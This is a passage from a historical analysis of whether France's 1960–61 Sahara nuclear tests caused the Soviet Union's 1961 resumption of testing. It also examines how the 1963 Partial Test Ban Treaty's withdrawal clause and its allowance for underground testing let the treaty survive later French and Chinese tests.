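In private that month, Khrushchev still said that American tests would prompt Soviet ones. On 26 July he told John McCloy, Kennedy's disarmament adviser, that Soviet scientists had suggested a 100-megaton bomb and needed test explosions to develop it. He had told them that the Americans might start testing "and thereby help us". He also repeated what he had said to Kennedy in Vienna: "[If] you begin tests, we will follow you" (*Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy*, Wilson Center, 1961). The CIA (1961) later judged that Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. An American test would have given them a much simpler justification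 than the French tests, which they could use only by making an argument about alliances.

### The statement of 30 August

TASS broadcast the Soviet decision at seven in the evening, Washington time, on 30 August, according to the State Department. It was already the next day in Moscow, so the Soviet text carries the date of 31 August. Two weeks later the Soviet representative at the United Nations asked for the full Russian version to be made an official document. In that document, Zorin (1961), in *Письмо Постоянного Представителя Союза Советских Социалистических Республик от 14 сентября 1961 г*, the statement takes up about fifteen pages. A rough count by subject gives the following:

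| Subject | Approximate pages |
|---|---|
| NATO threats over Germany, the decision to test, and the danger of nuclear war | 1½ |
| General disarmament, and why a test ban alone would not be enough | 2½ |
| The early American monopoly of atomic weapons and the Soviet halt of 1958 | 1 |
| The Geneva test-ban conference | 2 |
| The neutron bomb and expected American tests | ½ |
| The French tests | 2 |
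| Soviet regret at having to test | ½ |
| West Germany, the German peace treaty and West Berlin | 2 |
| Very large Soviet bombs, and closing appeals for peace | 2½ |

About a seventh of the Soviet statement dealt with France, roughly as much as the main passage on Germany and Berlin. The order matters more than the length, however, and the Soviet government began with Germany. It said that Western leaders were threatening war if it signed a peace treaty with East Germany, that it had therefore strengthened its defences, and that it had decided to test "for the same reason". After discussing France, it returned to Germany, accusing the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, of seeking revenge for the Second World War. It also reproached the Germans who voted for him and called the American and British reinforcements in West Berlin a provocation.

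The Soviet government raised the French tests more than halfway through its statement, after complaining that the United States was about to test underground. It said it could not ignore the French tests either. By its own account, then, the danger of war over Germany was its main reason for testing, and France was a supporting one. Khrushchev placed a similar emphasis when he met Nehru, the Indian prime minister, on 6 September. He defended the Soviet tests as a necessary response to Western threats, according to a summary of the Wilson Center's *Record of the Conversation of the Chairman of the Council of Ministers* (1961).

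In the pages on France, the Soviet government complained that a NATO member had exploded one device after another while the Soviet Union refrained from testing. It argued that if it did not respond, it and its allies would be at a disadvantage against the whole Western bloc. It invited American and British readers to imagine that Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally, was testing thermonuclear weapons while every other power abstained. It then asked whether NATO governments would accept such a threat to their security.

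The Soviet government also exaggerated its earlier warning. In May it had said that French tests "might" oblige it to resume testing, but in August it claimed to have warned that it would be forced to. It wrote that France was continuing to test despite the warning, although France had conducted no tests since the warning was issued.

The Soviet Union admitted that the French explosions were still fairly small, but considered their political effects far more dangerous because they had removed proposals for a permanent ban from consideration at Geneva. The history of the conference does not support this claim. The talks were at their most promising around the time of the first two French tests, and the U-2 affair did much more visible damage.

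The complaint about France's allies had a better basis. The Soviet government asked where the United States and Britain had been when France was setting off bombs in Africa, and accused them of encouraging France. As proof, it cited their refusal to support a UN resolution that called on states not to test. Both had voted against the resolution of November 1959, but it addressed only France. The Soviet description better fits the resolution of December 1960, which Britain voted for.

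Besides the United States and Britain, the Soviet government put some of the blame on many countries that had voted for the resolution. It wrote that they had in practice accepted France's defiance of it, had failed to rebuff the French in time, and so were partly responsible for the renewed arms race. This was a strange reproach to make as neutral leaders gathered in Belgrade. After the first French test, Ghana had frozen French assets and Morocco had recalled its ambassador, while Khrushchev had gone to France as de Gaulle's guest.

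Earlier in the statement, the Soviet government had argued against a separate test ban on much the same grounds as France. It said that a ban on its own would allow states that had already tested to go on building bombs to existing designs. Other states would try to develop their own weapons anyway, and supporters of disarmament would find their arguments hard to answer. It asked whether it was realistic to expect these countries to do nothing while they fell further behind. Couve de Murville had made a similar point in July, when he made an end to French testing conditional on the conversion of existing stocks. Four pages after using this argument to dismiss a separate ban, the Soviet government condemned France, which had acted on it.

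### The "common pool"

Czechoslovakia, the ally in the Soviet comparison, supported the Soviet Union in the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 5 September 1961 from the Permanent Mission of Czechoslovakia* (1961). Its government complained that the United States and Britain had ignored Soviet warnings and had done nothing to make France stop testing, despite repeated Soviet appeals. It also asserted that the Western powers "in fact have not stopped" their test explosions. Neither the United States nor Britain had tested since 1958, so this was true only if French tests counted as theirs.

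Four days later Khrushchev rejected Kennedy and Macmillan's proposal for an immediate ban on atmospheric tests. His reply, printed in full in a Soviet regional newspaper (Khrushchev (1961), in *Заявление Председателя Совета Министров СССР Н. С. Хрущева*), took the accusation about France further than before. He described a "division of roles" within NATO, in which the United States and Britain negotiated with the Soviet Union, and so delayed the improvement of Soviet weapons, while France exploded one device after another. He said the results of tests by any NATO power went into a common imperialist pool (*kotyol*, literally a cauldron or cooking pot).

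Sixteen months earlier he had told de Gaulle that he respected his efforts to pursue an independent policy. Now he said that only credulous people could have believed that France was testing on its own account.

As evidence that France was passing its test results to the United States, Khrushchev cited an agreement between the two countries on the military use of atomic energy, which Kennedy had just approved. But that agreement was about training French NATO forces, so the information would go mainly from the United States to France. Judging by the surviving records, an organised transfer of French test results to the United States is unlikely.

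He also counted the allies together when he said that the Soviet Union had carried out several times fewer tests than the United States, Britain and France, and was entitled to as many as they had. The official American count, almost 200 Western tests and about 55 Soviet ones, supports his claim that the Soviet Union had tested less. But only four of the Western tests were French, so the imbalance was almost the same without them. The Soviet Union had already claimed a right to match Western tests in the autumn of 1958, more than a year before the first French test.

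### Whether allies count as one side

The Soviet Union argued that the moratorium was a bargain between two military sides, and that France belonged to the Western one. By this reasoning, a French test was a test by the West, and it left the Soviet Union free to test as well.

Khrushchev tried to support this argument with the claim about a common pool, but it is stronger without that claim. Soviet military planners had to prepare for a war against all of NATO, in which French bombs would fall on Soviet targets whether or not France had shared its test measurements with the Americans. De Gaulle himself had told Khrushchev that the alliance was meant for war. France was therefore adding to the forces that the Soviet Union might have to face, at a time when neither the Soviet Union nor any of its allies was testing. The comparison with Czechoslovakia is fair, since the American government would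 hardly have ignored a series of Czechoslovak nuclear tests just because the Soviet Union had not carried them out itself.

The Western delegates at Geneva denied the charge of collusion, saying that they had neither helped France nor received its test results. They could also say that their governments had kept their own promises and did not control de Gaulle, who had already taken French ships out of NATO command. The comparison with Czechoslovakia fails on this point, since few people in 1961 would have believed that its government could test a bomb without Soviet consent. This is a good defence against the accusation of bad faith but not against the military complaint, because a French bomb would be just as dangerous to the Soviet Union even if the Americans had opposed it.

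In public, the American government focused on the threat in the Soviet announcement. After Kennedy met his advisers and congressional leaders on 31 August, the White House (1961) called the announcement "primarily a form of atomic blackmail".

A more effective reply would have been to compare the sizes of the explosions. The four Gerboise tests had a combined yield of little more than 80 kilotons at most. In its August statement, the Soviet government announced designs for bombs of 20, 30, 50 and 100 megatons, the smallest of which would be roughly 250 times as powerful as all the French tests together. A government can reasonably respond to an ally of its opponent, but the Soviet argument put no limit on the size of the response, and it would have applied even if France had tested only Gerboise Verte, which yielded about a kiloton.

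The same rule would have made the Soviet Union answerable for China, its own ally, which was also working on a bomb.

The Western governments were in a weaker position on France. They had rejected the Soviet draft article on a no-testing pledge by other states, and their offer of 3 September again covered only the three powers. In his reply, Khrushchev asked what would happen about France and complained that Kennedy and Macmillan professed concern about fallout but had never condemned the French for causing it. The two leaders could not promise that France would stop testing, because the French government had already dissociated itself from their offer.

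## Did the French tests cause the Soviet decision to resume?

The Soviet government had a reasonable military complaint about France, but it may have resumed testing for other reasons. The French tests could have been the main cause of the decision, one of several contributing causes, or only a public justification for it. We would expect different evidence in each case.

| Role of the French tests | Without them, the Soviet Union would have | Evidence to expect |
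|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Kept to the moratorium in the autumn of 1961 | The decision follows soon after a French test, and Soviet leaders give France as a leading reason in private |
| Contributing cause | Hesitated longer, or paid a higher political price for resuming | France appears in private among other reasons, and Soviet interest in a treaty falls as French testing continues |
| Public justification only | Resumed at about the same time with a different excuse | France appears in arguments meant to persuade critics but not in earlier private explanations |

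It is hard to tell whether the French tests contributed to the Soviet decision or only served to justify it, because politicians give minor reasons and convenient excuses in the same speeches. The claim that France was the main cause is easier to check, and the dates alone raise serious doubts about it.

### The order of events

France carried out no tests in the 127 days between Gerboise Verte, on 25 April 1961, and the Soviet announcement of 30 August. The 15 May warning had concerned further French tests, so its condition was never met. Charles Stelle, the acting American delegate at Geneva, pointed this out on 9 September, after Tsarapkin had read out Khrushchev's rejection of a ban on atmospheric tests.

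Stelle's rebuttal shows that the Soviet Union was not carrying out its warning. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the four earlier tests had gradually changed Soviet thinking, since a government may take months to react to an event.

The Soviet government decided to resume testing long before it announced the decision. On 5 July Khrushchev told China's deputy premier, Chen Yi, that the Presidium, the ruling committee of the Soviet Communist Party, had resolved to test, according to the *Record of a Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and Chen Yi* (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1961). The conversation took place 71 days after Gerboise Verte and 51 days after the Soviet warning, so the decision could have been a reaction to that test. But if the Soviet government issued the warning to stop France from testing, it gave up within eight weeks, even though France held no tests in that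 time.

Khrushchev told Chen Yi that the scientists would probably be ready in a month and a half or two months, which meant between about 20 August and 5 September. The first explosion came on 1 September. The Soviet timetable therefore depended on when the weapons were ready. If the Soviet government had waited another ten weeks, it could have pointed to Agathe, the first French underground test, on 7 November. That test would have met the condition in the warning and made it much easier to blame France.

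The Soviet Union had also kept to the moratorium for more than eighteen months after Gerboise Bleue, by far the most powerful of the French tests. The Geneva test-ban conference came closest to agreement in the spring of 1960, just after France fired its first two devices. If a French explosion had been enough to make the Soviet Union resume testing, it should have done so then, so something else must have changed by the summer of 1961.

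The Soviet delegation had lost interest in a quick treaty before the fourth French test, Gerboise Verte, which weakens the argument that this test mattered because it showed that France would not stop. According to a State Department note, the American delegation reported on 21 April, four days before the test, that the Soviet side had not moved "in even the most minute particular" since the talks resumed in March. John McCloy concluded in a memorandum for a meeting on 22 April that the Soviet negotiators meant to avoid an early agreement.

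Stelle later attributed this obstruction to a Soviet decision to test. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and the Chen Yi conversation proves only that the decision existed by 5 July. Still, the stalemate in March and April cannot have been a reaction to the fourth French test, which had not yet taken place, though the three earlier tests could have contributed to it.

### How long the Soviet series took to prepare

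In 1958 Khrushchev dismissed a one-year pause in testing as meaningless because preparing a new series took about a year anyway. By that estimate, work on the September 1961 series would have begun around September 1960, when France had fired two devices and had two more to come. The figure is only a rough guide, since he was arguing against an American offer at the time. The CIA's secret assessment *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) also put the start of the work well before the decision, judging that the Soviet Union had been getting its test sites ready for "many months" in case it needed them.

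Preparing a test site does not commit a government to using it. The Soviet Union expected the United States to resume testing and had threatened in July 1960 to resume too if that happened, so it would have wanted a site ready whatever France was doing.

Soviet weapon designers were also pressing for tests. In a conversation published by the Wilson Center, Khrushchev told McCloy on 26 July that "many scientific discoveries and inventions have accumulated" and that the designers wanted to try them out. He had told Chen Yi that the tests would produce a 1.5-megaton bomb that was 50 per cent more effective than the existing one but no heavier. Alternatively, the designers could keep the same power and make the bomb lighter, so that it could travel several thousand kilometres further. The Soviet Union would have wanted both improvements for use against the United States even if France had never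 built a bomb.

The Soviet interest in very large explosions may also have predated the French tests. Khrushchev told Nehru in September 1961 that the Soviet Union had wanted to test some powerful bombs five years earlier, but dropped the idea because scientists warned that windows might crack in Norway. According to the record, he was joking, so the story may not be reliable. If there was truth in it, the plan dated from about 1956, when France had only just decided to build a bomb, if it had decided at all.

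Khrushchev announced the new tests to his weapon scientists at a meeting in the Kremlin in July. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*, only Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet hydrogen bombs, objected openly. He argued that the tests would bring little technical benefit and would damage international security. Khrushchev was outraged and said he would be a "jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. Sakharov nevertheless helped prepare the tests.

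The Presidium had already decided to resume testing, so Khrushchev was giving the scientists an order at this meeting. Sakharov's objection also makes it harder to explain the decision by technical need alone, because he was well placed to judge what the tests would teach and thought they would teach little. Other designers probably disagreed, or they would not have pressed for tests, but Khrushchev's anger suggests he also had political reasons.

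### Four explosions against more than thirty

The four Gerboise tests took place over fourteen months and, by the highest estimates, yielded 70, 5, 5 and 1.2 kilotons, or about 81 kilotons in all. The Soviet Union exploded more than thirty devices between 1 September and the middle of November 1961. On 6 September Khrushchev told Nehru that the Soviet Union had already conducted three tests, one fewer than France's four.

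The largest Soviet explosion took place on 30 October over Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic island. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives its yield as 50 megatons, roughly 600 times the 81 kilotons released by all the French tests together. Including the other Soviet explosions would make the ratio larger.

These figures do not rule out that the Soviet Union was responding to France, because a government may react to a small provocation on a very large scale. The kinds of weapons it tested are better evidence, because a response to France would have needed few of them. Khrushchev told Nehru that the first three explosions were tests of small anti-missile and anti-aircraft weapons. France had no nuclear missiles to shoot down, while the United States was building large numbers of them. The lighter warheads that Khrushchev had described to Chen Yi would allow missiles to reach further,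 which mattered for attacking North America but hardly for attacking France.

### What Khrushchev told Chen Yi

Khrushchev told Chen Yi that he was testing because of Germany. West Berlin lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had been there since the end of the Second World War. Khrushchev planned to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by the end of 1961 and maintained that this would end the Western powers' occupation rights in the city, but they refused to give up those rights. He said that the two sides would find out "whose nerves are stronger" and put the chance of war at about five per cent.

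He told Chen Yi that the tests would help "in the struggle to solve the German question" and be a good way to put pressure on the West. He also said that before the first explosion his government would publish a declaration that would explain its motives and "cast the responsibility on the imperialists". The statement of 30 August, with its two pages on France, came exactly eight weeks later.

When Khrushchev gave Chen Yi the reasons for the decision to resume testing, he did not mention the French explosions. On the same day, the Soviet government told the United States in a diplomatic note that it had strictly kept its pledge on testing despite those explosions. This was literally true, since it had not yet tested, but the Presidium had already decided to resume.

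France did come up in the conversation, but in connection with Berlin. De Gaulle had announced that he would move an army division from Algeria to Europe, and Khrushchev intended to counter this partly by suspending planned cuts in the Soviet armed forces. He ridiculed de Gaulle for thinking one division could make a difference.

This is the best single piece of evidence about the Soviet motive, because Khrushchev was speaking before the Soviet Union resumed testing, to an ally who promised to keep the information secret. But he might have avoided mentioning the French tests to Chen Yi because China was working on its own bomb and did not want a three-power test ban. Khrushchev could hardly complain to him about a country that insisted on testing after others had stopped, when China intended to do the same. He may also have stressed putting pressure on the West in order to please Chen. He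 joked that he was moving towards the Chinese view that the imperialists were "paper tigers".

On 14 September Khrushchev received Guinea's ambassador, Sory Kaba, a more natural audience for complaints about France because Guinea had campaigned against the Sahara tests. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Reception of Sory Kaba, Ambassador of the Republic of Guinea* (1961), Khrushchev mentions de Gaulle's surprise when Guinea voted for independence, and defends the Soviet tests by accusing the imperialists of wanting to take people's lives, but does not mention the French tests. The record is barely more than a page long, and Kaba had already praised the Soviet decision, so Khrushchev had no need to win him over. Still, if the French tests had been prominent in his mind, he could easily have brought them up here.

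### The American intelligence estimate

The American assessment of 7 September, SNIE 11-11-61, addressed why the Soviet Union had resumed testing, but it did not mention France. It drew on the intelligence branches of the State Department, the armed services and the Atomic Energy Commission, as well as the CIA.

The analysts gave two main reasons. The first was that Soviet designers needed tests to develop missile defences, which the analysts thought was probably the most urgent task, and to develop bombs that were very powerful, lighter, or used less nuclear material. The second was Berlin, which "almost certainly played a major role" in the timing. Khrushchev had hoped that his threats would bring concessions, but the West had responded with its own military preparations.

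The estimate also gave two possible reasons, neither dependent on French actions, why the Soviet government made its announcement just before the neutral leaders met in Belgrade. The analysts thought Moscow expected the conference to oppose any resumption of testing and preferred to act before the delegates condemned it. It may also have wanted to get ahead of new Western proposals at Geneva, which neutral countries were likely to welcome.

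The estimate was secret, so it was not propaganda, but it was written without access to the Presidium and got the order of events wrong. It placed the Soviet decision "probably in late July", after an air show, a halt to troop reductions and a larger defence budget had all failed to impress the West. The conversation with Chen Yi shows that the decision to test came first. On 5 July Khrushchev was still planning the 8 July speech in which he would announce the halt to troop reductions and the extra spending.

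The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961) of 31 August makes a similar mistake. It attributes the announcement to Khrushchev's concern that closing the Berlin border had damaged his chances of winning concessions. The border closed on 13 August, more than five weeks after he had told Chen Yi of the decision. His concern may have affected the announcement's wording or date, but it cannot have caused the decision.

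In both cases the analysts were probably right that Berlin mattered, but they worked out the details by assuming that each public event led to the next. An account that goes from Gerboise Verte to the 15 May warning to the Soviet announcement makes the same assumption about France, treating the three events as a provocation, a threat and the carrying out of the threat. The Soviet leaders decided in secret at some point before 5 July, and the order of public events does not show why.

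The estimate's silence about France does not prove that the French tests had no influence either. The analysts may have considered France and dismissed it, or never thought about it. An American agency might also have been slow to see an ally's tests as a serious threat to the Soviet Union. The weekly summary noted that the Soviet statement recalled earlier warnings about France, but left France out of its own explanation. The White House paid France no more attention. In a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, it said the "pretext" for the Soviet tests was a crisis that the Soviet Union had itself created.

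### What Khrushchev told Nehru

Nehru arrived in Moscow in early September with an appeal for peace from the Belgrade conference. On 6 September he told Khrushchev that the Soviet decision had been a blow to the world public, which had believed, partly because of Khrushchev's own statements, that nuclear testing was over.

Khrushchev replied that the West had forced the decision on him, according to the record published by the Wilson Center. He said the Soviet Union had proposed a German peace treaty and the West had answered with threats of war, so he could either capitulate or show his strength. He added that he would have been unworthy of his position if he had not decided to test.

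He mentioned the French tests only towards the end of the conversation, while complaining about Western appeals over fallout. He found it surprising that the United States and Britain appealed to him and not to their French allies, who were testing and did not plan to stop. He was accusing them of hypocrisy, and he did not give the French tests as a reason for his decision. Judging by this conversation alone, France had little influence on that decision.

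The next day, Khrushchev offered to set out the "thought process" behind the decision, according to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation of N.S. Khrushchev with the Prime Minister of India* (1961). Near the beginning, he said that France had continued to test during the negotiations, that the Soviet Union had condemned this, and that the world public had "remained calm". He then called inspection espionage and said that a test ban would let the nuclear powers go on making bombs.

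He then cited France again as an example of a wider danger. Other countries would build and test nuclear weapons, he said, and if the Soviet Union objected, they would ask whether it wanted to keep a monopoly. He said it would have no convincing answer, and that only complete disarmament would put all countries on an equal footing. "This is what we were guided by when making our decision", he told Nehru. Later he named Sweden and Israel as countries that might soon have a bomb.

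This passage is the most direct private evidence that French testing influenced the decision. The archive's summary of the conversation mentions Western threats and the failure of disarmament talks, which fairly reflects the overall emphasis, but it leaves out France.

There are reasons not to take the passage at face value. Khrushchev was speaking to Nehru, a critic whose good opinion he wanted, a week after the Soviet tests began. India's July memorandum had put the main blame on any state that resumed tests. An explanation based on disarmament and the spread of nuclear weapons was more likely to appeal to Nehru than the one Khrushchev had given Chen Yi, which was about putting pressure on the West.

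He was also careless with facts. He claimed that the world had not protested against the French tests, which was plainly false. Ghana's president, Nkrumah, had frozen French assets because of them, and had joined the meeting the day before. He also repeated a rumour that West Germany was taking part in the French tests, and said that the largest bomb in the Soviet series would be 20 megatons, less than eight weeks before the Soviet Union exploded one of 50 megatons. The plan may have changed in the meantime, but these conversations are an unreliable guide even to matters he controlled.

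A fear that more countries would build bombs could explain why the Soviet Union no longer wanted a separate test ban, but not why it needed to explode bombs of its own, since Soviet tests would do nothing to hold back France, Sweden or Israel. Khrushchev told Nehru that testing would help people see the urgent need for disarmament, but that was a weak reason for building the most powerful weapons in the world.

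### A treaty that was worth less

The strongest argument that the French tests influenced the Soviet decision is therefore that they made a test ban treaty less valuable to the Soviet Union. A treaty would have required it to admit inspectors, whom its leaders regarded as spies, in return for an end to American and British testing. If France kept testing, the Soviet Union would have to accept the same inspectors and get less in return. The less Soviet leaders expected to gain from a treaty, the less reason they had to preserve the moratorium during the talks.

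Khrushchev made this argument to McCloy on 26 July. He said that de Gaulle was continuing to test and that others might follow him, and asked, "What is the sense then in an agreement?" He had said much the same to the Soviet public in June and repeated it to Nehru in September. These were three very different audiences, which makes it more likely that he believed it.

McCloy drew the opposite conclusion. He told Khrushchev that the French tests had no significance, and that a three-power agreement might be the best way to stop them because it would put de Gaulle under great pressure. That was uncertain, since the Americans had applied so little pressure before. But the Soviet decision to resume testing was a poor way to restrain France, because it removed whatever embarrassment France still felt about being the only country testing.

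Khrushchev also told McCloy that his main reason for turning against the treaty was the Congo, and denied McCloy's suspicion that China had pressed him to change his position. The United Nations had sent troops to the Congo in 1960, and Khrushchev thought that its secretary-general, Dag Hammarskjöld, had used the operation to help the West. He would therefore no longer trust any single official to run inspections in the Soviet Union. He mentioned de Gaulle in the same answer, but only after the Congo.

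China would also have been outside a three-power treaty. Khrushchev told McCloy that if he were in Mao Zedong's place, he would test a bomb as soon as he had one. The Soviet Union could not guarantee China's restraint any more than the United States could guarantee France's, so the treaty would have had this weakness even if France had never tested, although the French explosions made it visible sooner.

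The conversation with McCloy is weaker evidence than it first appears. Khrushchev told him that he was under strong pressure to test and had "been able to counter this for the time being", but three weeks earlier he had told Chen Yi that the decision was already made. Either Khrushchev was misleading McCloy or he thought he could still reverse the decision. If he was misleading McCloy, his remarks about France may have been a rehearsal of the public explanation.

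### A lower political cost

The French tests could also have made it easier for the Soviet Union to leave the moratorium by giving it someone else to blame. Both sides were thinking about blame that summer. After the Vienna meeting, Kennedy told congressional leaders that the Soviet Union had lost interest in a test ban, and discussed how to end the talks so that "the Soviets would seem to be responsible" (the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*).

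France had carried out the only Western nuclear tests since 1958. Without them, the Soviet government could have accused the West only of preparing to test, not of testing.

There is some evidence that the French tests made it less clear who was responsible. On 7 September Nehru expressed concern about the harm that would follow "if explosions are conducted in America, the Sahara, and the Soviet Union". France had not tested for more than four months, yet he listed the Sahara alongside the Soviet Union, which had just begun a large new series. But he had clearly criticized the Soviet decision the day before, and nothing in either record suggests that he thought the French tests excused it.

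Khrushchev was willing to face considerable opposition to the tests. He had told Chen Yi to expect "a wave of discontent" and said that it would be stupid to give up the tests because pacifists disliked them, so he would probably have gone ahead even with a somewhat weaker excuse.

The Soviet government did not rely on the argument about France for long either. In June 1962, arguing with Stelle at another Geneva conference, Zorin blamed the United States because Eisenhower had ended its commitment not to test in December 1959. *Chilly Atmosphere At Geneva Arms Talks*, a newspaper report on the session, attributes this account to Western sources. Zorin may have raised France at other times, but this argument did not depend on it. The argument was also strange, since the Soviet Union had kept to the moratorium for twenty months after Eisenhower's statement.

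Khrushchev would probably have resumed testing in the autumn of 1961 even if France had not tested, though with one fewer public justification. He would still have wanted to force a settlement over Berlin, distrusted inspectors and expected the Americans to test before long, and his designers would still have had new weapons to try out. Without the Berlin crisis, the French tests might well have led only to more complaints, as they had in 1960, although the comparison is imperfect because the U-2 affair and the Congo had also damaged relations in the meantime. The French tests probably made the treaty seem less worth saving and the decision a little easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that the Soviet Union needed them to decide to resume.

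## Why the 1963 test ban survived French and Chinese tests

The Soviet Union had blamed French explosions for its return to testing, but less than two years later it agreed to a test ban that again left France outside. The Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. France and China refused to join, and both later tested in the atmosphere, but none of the three original parties withdrew. China's atmospheric tests began with its first bomb in October 1964 and continued until 1980. France carried out 44 atmospheric tests in the Pacific between 1966 and 1974, according to Burrows and colleagues.

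The later French tests were also far more powerful. Burrows and colleagues put the combined yield of all French atmospheric tests at about 10 megatons, of which the four Gerboise tests account for less than 1 percent. The moratorium collapsed after the smaller tests and the treaty survived the larger ones, so the size of French testing did not decide the outcome.

### Negotiating around two outsiders

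On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev handed the Western negotiators a draft treaty that referred to France. Lord Hailsham, who led the British delegation, did not see how anyone could secure the agreement of a country that was not represented at the talks. Khrushchev soon gave way, the American negotiator Averell Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. Khrushchev said that he had mentioned France only to draw attention to the problem and that a French signature was not a condition for agreement, but he reserved the Soviet position in case France stayed out.

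The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said that if France kept testing, his government would have to examine the situation. Harriman answered by raising China. He and Hailsham promised to talk to the French but could guarantee nothing. Harriman's *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* records Gromyko's remark that Hailsham knew his own family best, and Hailsham's reply that many of them were charming but quite difficult.

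In 1961 only the Soviet Union could complain that an ally of the other side was already testing. By 1963 the Americans expected a Chinese test, and each side had an outsider to worry about. When Gromyko proposed a public statement on France, Washington told Harriman to warn him that the United States would then have to make a similar one about China. A note to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Kennedy* records this instruction. At that meeting Kennedy decided that a Chinese refusal to sign would not be a reason to withdraw, but that he would reconsider if China was about to test.

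Kennedy also tried to bring France into the test ban. He approved a letter to de Gaulle that mentioned possible nuclear assistance, but kept the wording vague even though his ambassador in Paris wanted it more precise. Burrows and colleagues report that the offer depended on France giving up atmospheric tests. De Gaulle replied that American help would come with conditions, and that French weapons were not advanced enough for testing to move underground. France was already testing underground in Algeria, but none of those explosions exceeded 127 kilotons. It still had to develop a hydrogen bomb, and the first one it tested, in 1968, yielded 2.6 megatons.

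The Americans had passed up a similar bargain in 1960, when France did not yet have a usable bomb and needed help more.

### From the draft of April 1961 to Article IV

The treaty that the United States and Britain had proposed at Geneva on 18 April 1961 also covered most underground tests, so it needed an international control organisation. Menzies listed the concessions the two governments had made to get it accepted, including equal numbers of Western and Soviet-bloc seats on the control commission and a Soviet veto over the annual budget. A country that joined later would have had to accept the control system too. The 1963 treaty set up no organisation. Any state could join by signing and ratifying, or by acceding later, although the three original parties kept a veto over amendments.

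The 1963 treaty kept the Geneva talks' rule on helping countries that had not joined almost unchanged. Its parties could not assist the kinds of test it prohibited, but they did not have to stop those countries from conducting them.

The two texts differed more on withdrawal. The April 1961 draft let a party leave if others failed to carry out the treaty, including by not installing the control system, but it did not list a test by a country outside the treaty as a reason. If the three powers had signed it that spring, a further French explosion would have given the Soviet Union no express right to withdraw. Western governments added such a right in their next draft, in August 1962, and then negotiated its wording in Moscow.

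| Text | What allows a party to leave | Does an outsider's test count? |
|---|---|---|
| US–British draft, April 1961 | Failure to carry out the treaty or its control system | Not expressly |
| US–British draft, August 1962 | Several listed reasons, including a violation by a party or a dangerous test by a non-party | Yes, if it might endanger the leaving party's security |
| American draft, 17 July 1963 | A violation by a party, or a prohibited test by "any other state" | Yes |
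| Article IV, as signed | "Extraordinary events" that relate to the treaty's subject matter and jeopardise supreme interests | Yes, if the leaving party decides that it does |

Gromyko did not want a withdrawal clause. He argued that any state could leave a treaty that endangered it, and that saying so in the text would weaken the treaty in the public's eyes. Harriman answered that the Senate might refuse to approve a treaty without one. Hailsham, a lawyer, argued more generally that without a rule on notice, a party might leave suddenly. The Soviet Union had given two days' notice in 1961.

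Harriman and his colleague Adrian Fisher give the text of the American draft of 17 July in *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18*. A party that wanted to withdraw would have had to consult the others and give notice between 60 and 120 days after the test it objected to, so it could not have used an old French test to justify withdrawing years later.

Gromyko rejected any direct reference to nuclear explosions because he wanted to avoid even hinting to China that the treaty was written with its future actions in mind (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005, *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*). On 19 July Harriman suggested that the talks might fail over this point. Gromyko replied that broader language would cover explosions anyway, and that "all of us would understand" what it meant (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*). Three days later they settled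 the matter, partly by changing the English translation. The Russian text stayed the same, but in the English version "extraordinary circumstances" became "extraordinary events" and "contents" became "subject matter" (U.S. State Department, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*).

Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration. A party may withdraw if it "decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject matter have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it must give all other parties three months' notice. No other party has to agree. The signed text omits the conference to assess the situation that an earlier Western proposal had included, and it also omits the time limit on old grievances. Bunn and Timerbaev write at one point that the article requires a statement of reasons and at another that it does not, but the *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere* (1963)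 requires only the notice.

The Soviet Union could therefore have used French tests to justify leaving the treaty almost as easily as it had used them to justify leaving the moratorium. The three-month delay would have given other governments time to protest or make an offer, but it would not have stopped a government determined to leave. The withdrawal clause probably did more to win Senate approval for the treaty than to keep countries in it.

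### Room to respond underground

The freedom to test underground better explains the treaty's survival. A participant in the moratorium that wanted to answer a French test with one of its own had to break the moratorium, whereas a party to the treaty could keep improving its weapons underground as long as no radioactive debris crossed its borders. American military leaders accepted the treaty only on conditions that included a strong underground programme. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers develop their arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union later carried out well over a thousand underground tests.

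The American reaction to China's first bomb fits this explanation. Kennedy had planned to reconsider the treaty if China was about to test. After the explosion in October 1964, his successor, Lyndon Johnson, said the United States would continue to support the treaty and called on China to join. American designers could keep working in Nevada, so staying in the treaty did little to hold them back.

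The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspectors, because each side could detect tests in the atmosphere from outside the other's territory. This made agreement easier, and it meant that French or Chinese tests could not raise fears that a party was hiding tests in the air. But the Soviet Union had not accepted a similar offer from Kennedy and Macmillan in September 1961, though it too was easy to verify. The law article *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that the Soviet Union had always rejected this approach before 1963. Khrushchev objected in 1961 that the West would go on improving its weapons underground, which the later treaty allowed. Schmalberger warns that arguments about verification can hide a lack of political will, and the Soviet change of mind is a good example.

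The 1961 offer and the 1963 treaty had much the same scope, and France was outside both, so something other than their terms must explain why the Soviet Union refused one and accepted the other. The most obvious change is that the two superpowers had tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev told Harriman in July 1963 that there had been enough tests and that it was "hardly necessary" to continue them. By then his designers had tested the weapons that were waiting in the summer of 1961, so he had less to lose from a halt.

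This lead over the outsiders also made their tests easier to tolerate. In a private meeting that month, Gromyko called France a nuclear power, "although perhaps not very important one" (Harriman, in *Telegram 274 from Moscow, July 23*). In 1961 his government had presented much smaller French explosions as a danger it could not ignore. France had not become less capable since then, so the Soviet government's need for that argument had changed more than the French threat had.

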